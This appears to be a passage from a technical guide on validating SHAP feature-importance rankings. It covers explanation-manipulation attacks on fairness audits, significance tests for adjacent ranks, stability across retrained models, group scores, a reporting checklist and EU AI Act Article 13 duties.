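Their figures for age are for explanations of individual people, and the largest shifts are extreme cases. Global rankings may change less, because increases and decreases in different rows can partly offset each other. But a company could exploit the effect to make age look unimportant. The researchers designed an attack that searches for age ranges that do this while the explanation still matches the model's decision. They also describe an earlier attack, Fool SHAP, which gets a similar result by choosing the background rows. An outside auditor should therefore choose both the encoding and the background.

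The analyst can compare the SHAP ranking computed on the rawest available feature values with rankings computed on one or two reasonable groupings of them. If a protected feature such as age or race ranks as unimportant only after regrouping, the analyst can't conclude that the model ignores it. Each additional encoding requires another SHAP run, and the model must be retrained if it can't accept the new values.

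### Do neighbouring ranks really differ?

With all the settings fixed, the scores still come from a limited sample of rows. The standard error $s_i$ of a feature's score is the standard deviation of its absolute SHAP values divided by the square root of the number of rows. Goldwasser and Hooker use these errors to test a finished ranking. For two features with scores $I_a>I_b$, their test depends on

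$$z=\frac{I_a-I_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}} .$$

The p-value is usually that of an ordinary two-sided test, $2(1-\Phi(z))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is larger if a third feature's score lies between $I_a$ and the average of the two scores weighted toward the more precise one.

The procedure starts with the top-ranked feature and tests it against every lower-ranked feature. If every p-value is at most 5%, the first rank is confirmed and the procedure moves on to the second feature. It stops at the first feature that fails. The chance that all the confirmed ranks are correct is then at least 95%. Analysts who only need to know which features belong in, say, the top five can use another version, which tests each of the five against each feature outside the list.

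Suppose the top two scores are 0.50 and 0.45, each with a standard error of 0.02. Then $z=1.77$ and the p-value is 0.08, so the analyst should report the two features as tied. With four times as many rows and the same scores, the standard errors would be 0.01 and the p-value 0.0004. Given enough rows, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so readers also need to see how large the difference is.

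The test assumes that the scores are independent, but mean absolute SHAP values are calculated from the same rows. Goldwasser and Hooker found their procedures valid and somewhat conservative in experiments. For a single pair of features, you can avoid the assumption by calculating $|\phi_a|-|\phi_b|$ in every row and testing whether the average difference is zero. Both tests take seconds once you have the SHAP values, but neither removes the upward bias that noisy Kernel SHAP estimates cause in small scores.

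### Does the ranking survive retraining?

The rank test treats the model as fixed, but a conclusion about the data should also hold for other models that predict equally well. For each of their 81 datasets, Wang and colleagues selected the ten best models, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other, and ranked the features by SHAP in each model. In one dataset with 20 features, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. On average, a feature's best and worst ranks differed by about a tenth of the number of features, or two places out of 20.

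The researchers measured agreement by averaging the rank correlation across every pair of models. They then checked whether datasets with more agreement had more accurate explanations.

| Measure of agreement between models | Correlation with correct ranking | Correlation with correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Similar SHAP rankings | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Same predictions | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Disagreement between the models' SHAP rankings is a useful warning that the importance ranking may be wrong, but a weak warning about direction. Matching predictions are almost no evidence that the ranking is right. Rankings that agree closely can also be wrong, because all the models may rely on the same stand-in for the real cause, for example if the table records the stand-in more precisely. Averaging SHAP values over the ten models improved the direction results somewhat, but the worst cases remained.

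If two features swap ranks across several equally accurate models, the analyst shouldn't conclude that one matters more in the data. A bank that only wants to explain the model it already uses can skip comparing models, since the others don't score its applicants.

Retraining usually takes more computation than the other checks. At the speed that Lundberg and colleagues reported for a model with 1,000 trees, explaining 1,000 rows takes about 80 seconds, so doing this for ten such models takes about 13 minutes plus the training time. Kernel SHAP with 100 features, 100 background rows and its default number of feature sets requires about 225 million predictions to explain 1,000 rows, or 2.2 billion for ten models.

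### Direction, additivity, groups and dropped features

Earlier sections described the tools for the remaining checks, and an analyst needs only those that match the intended conclusion.

| Intended conclusion | What to compute | Result that rules it out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the feature raises the prediction | φ-table coefficient and fidelity, then ICE curves for a sample of rows | Some curves fall within the realistic range; an unclear coefficient or low fidelity is a warning | A regression with resampling, plus one prediction per row and feature value |
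| The dependence plot shows how the prediction changes | The explanation card's envelope | The envelope is wide compared with the rise or fall in the plot | About 1,000 predictions for 50 rows and 20 feature values |
| One group of correlated features matters more than another | Group scores from signed SHAP values | The order changes under another reasonable grouping | Almost nothing |
| The model can do without the feature | SHAP scores on a table with every column shuffled, then retraining without the feature and without its whole correlated group | Accuracy on new data falls noticeably | One SHAP run on the shuffled table and at least two retrainings |

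For a group $G$ of features, the analyst adds the signed SHAP values within each row before taking absolute values, as in the previous section:

$$I_G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i(x^{(k)})\Bigr| .$$

The score for a group of features can be found by adding their SHAP values within each row, then averaging the absolute values of those sums. Adding up the features' bars in a bar chart instead would count contributions that cancel within a row. The same formula works for a category that the table spreads over several yes-or-no columns. Suppose 20% of people smoke, and a model adds 0.5 for "smoker: yes" and subtracts 0.5 for "smoker: no". The chart shows two bars of 0.16, but the group score is 0.32, the same as for a single column that raises the prediction by 1 for smokers.

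Large groups tend to score higher because they contain more features, so the analyst should choose the groups from the correlations or knowledge of the subject before looking at the SHAP values. The alternative summaries, such as the range, are better than another average for checking a claim that a feature hardly matters to anyone.

### What to report

Readers can judge these checks only if the report includes the choices behind them. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use additive attributions. Applied to SHAP, it asks researchers to state:

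1. the model, its training data and the output scale;
2. what counts as a feature, how features are grouped and how the chart transforms the values;
3. the background data;
4. the value function;
5. the calculation method, including how it samples sets of features;
6. which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't;
7. the approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty;
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the explanation changes when the model's parameters become random;
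9. one measure of how faithful the explanation is to the model and one of its stability;
10. the known problems that may apply.

The report can be short. In one example, a paragraph is enough for a credit-risk model with 14 features. It lists 1,000 background rows, exact interventional SHAP values and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. It also includes a warning that interventional SHAP gives such a correlated pair too little joint credit, but this isn't always true. In the model $x_1-x_2$ from the previous section, the two features' separate scores were much larger than their joint effect.

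The checklist is for explanations of single predictions, so a report of a global ranking also needs to state which rows the analyst averaged over, which summary statistic the ranking uses, and which ranks passed the test. The suggested stability measures mainly concern small changes to the input or noise in the calculation, so the report also needs the results of retraining. Sarpong and Commey offer their checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

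### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems will have a legal duty to supply information of this kind, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. They must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations and professionals that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output, and give deployers the information they need to interpret it.

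Article 13 doesn't mention SHAP or require any particular method of explanation. But a provider that relies on SHAP charts to meet its requirements has good reason to explain which conclusions the charts don't support, since the instructions must be correct and complete.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 and set two starting dates:

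- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their role in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The rules generally apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

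In their own legal analysis, Günther and colleagues argue that their explanation cards "could help" providers meet Article 13, because a card explains an output and states the limits of the explanation. They add that organisations using high-risk systems could draw on the cards when they owe an explanation to someone affected by a decision, a separate duty under Article 86. They expect providers to rely heavily on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies are still developing. Once the EU has published references to those standards in its Official Journal, providers that follow them will be legally presumed to comply, but using an explanation card does not create that presumption.
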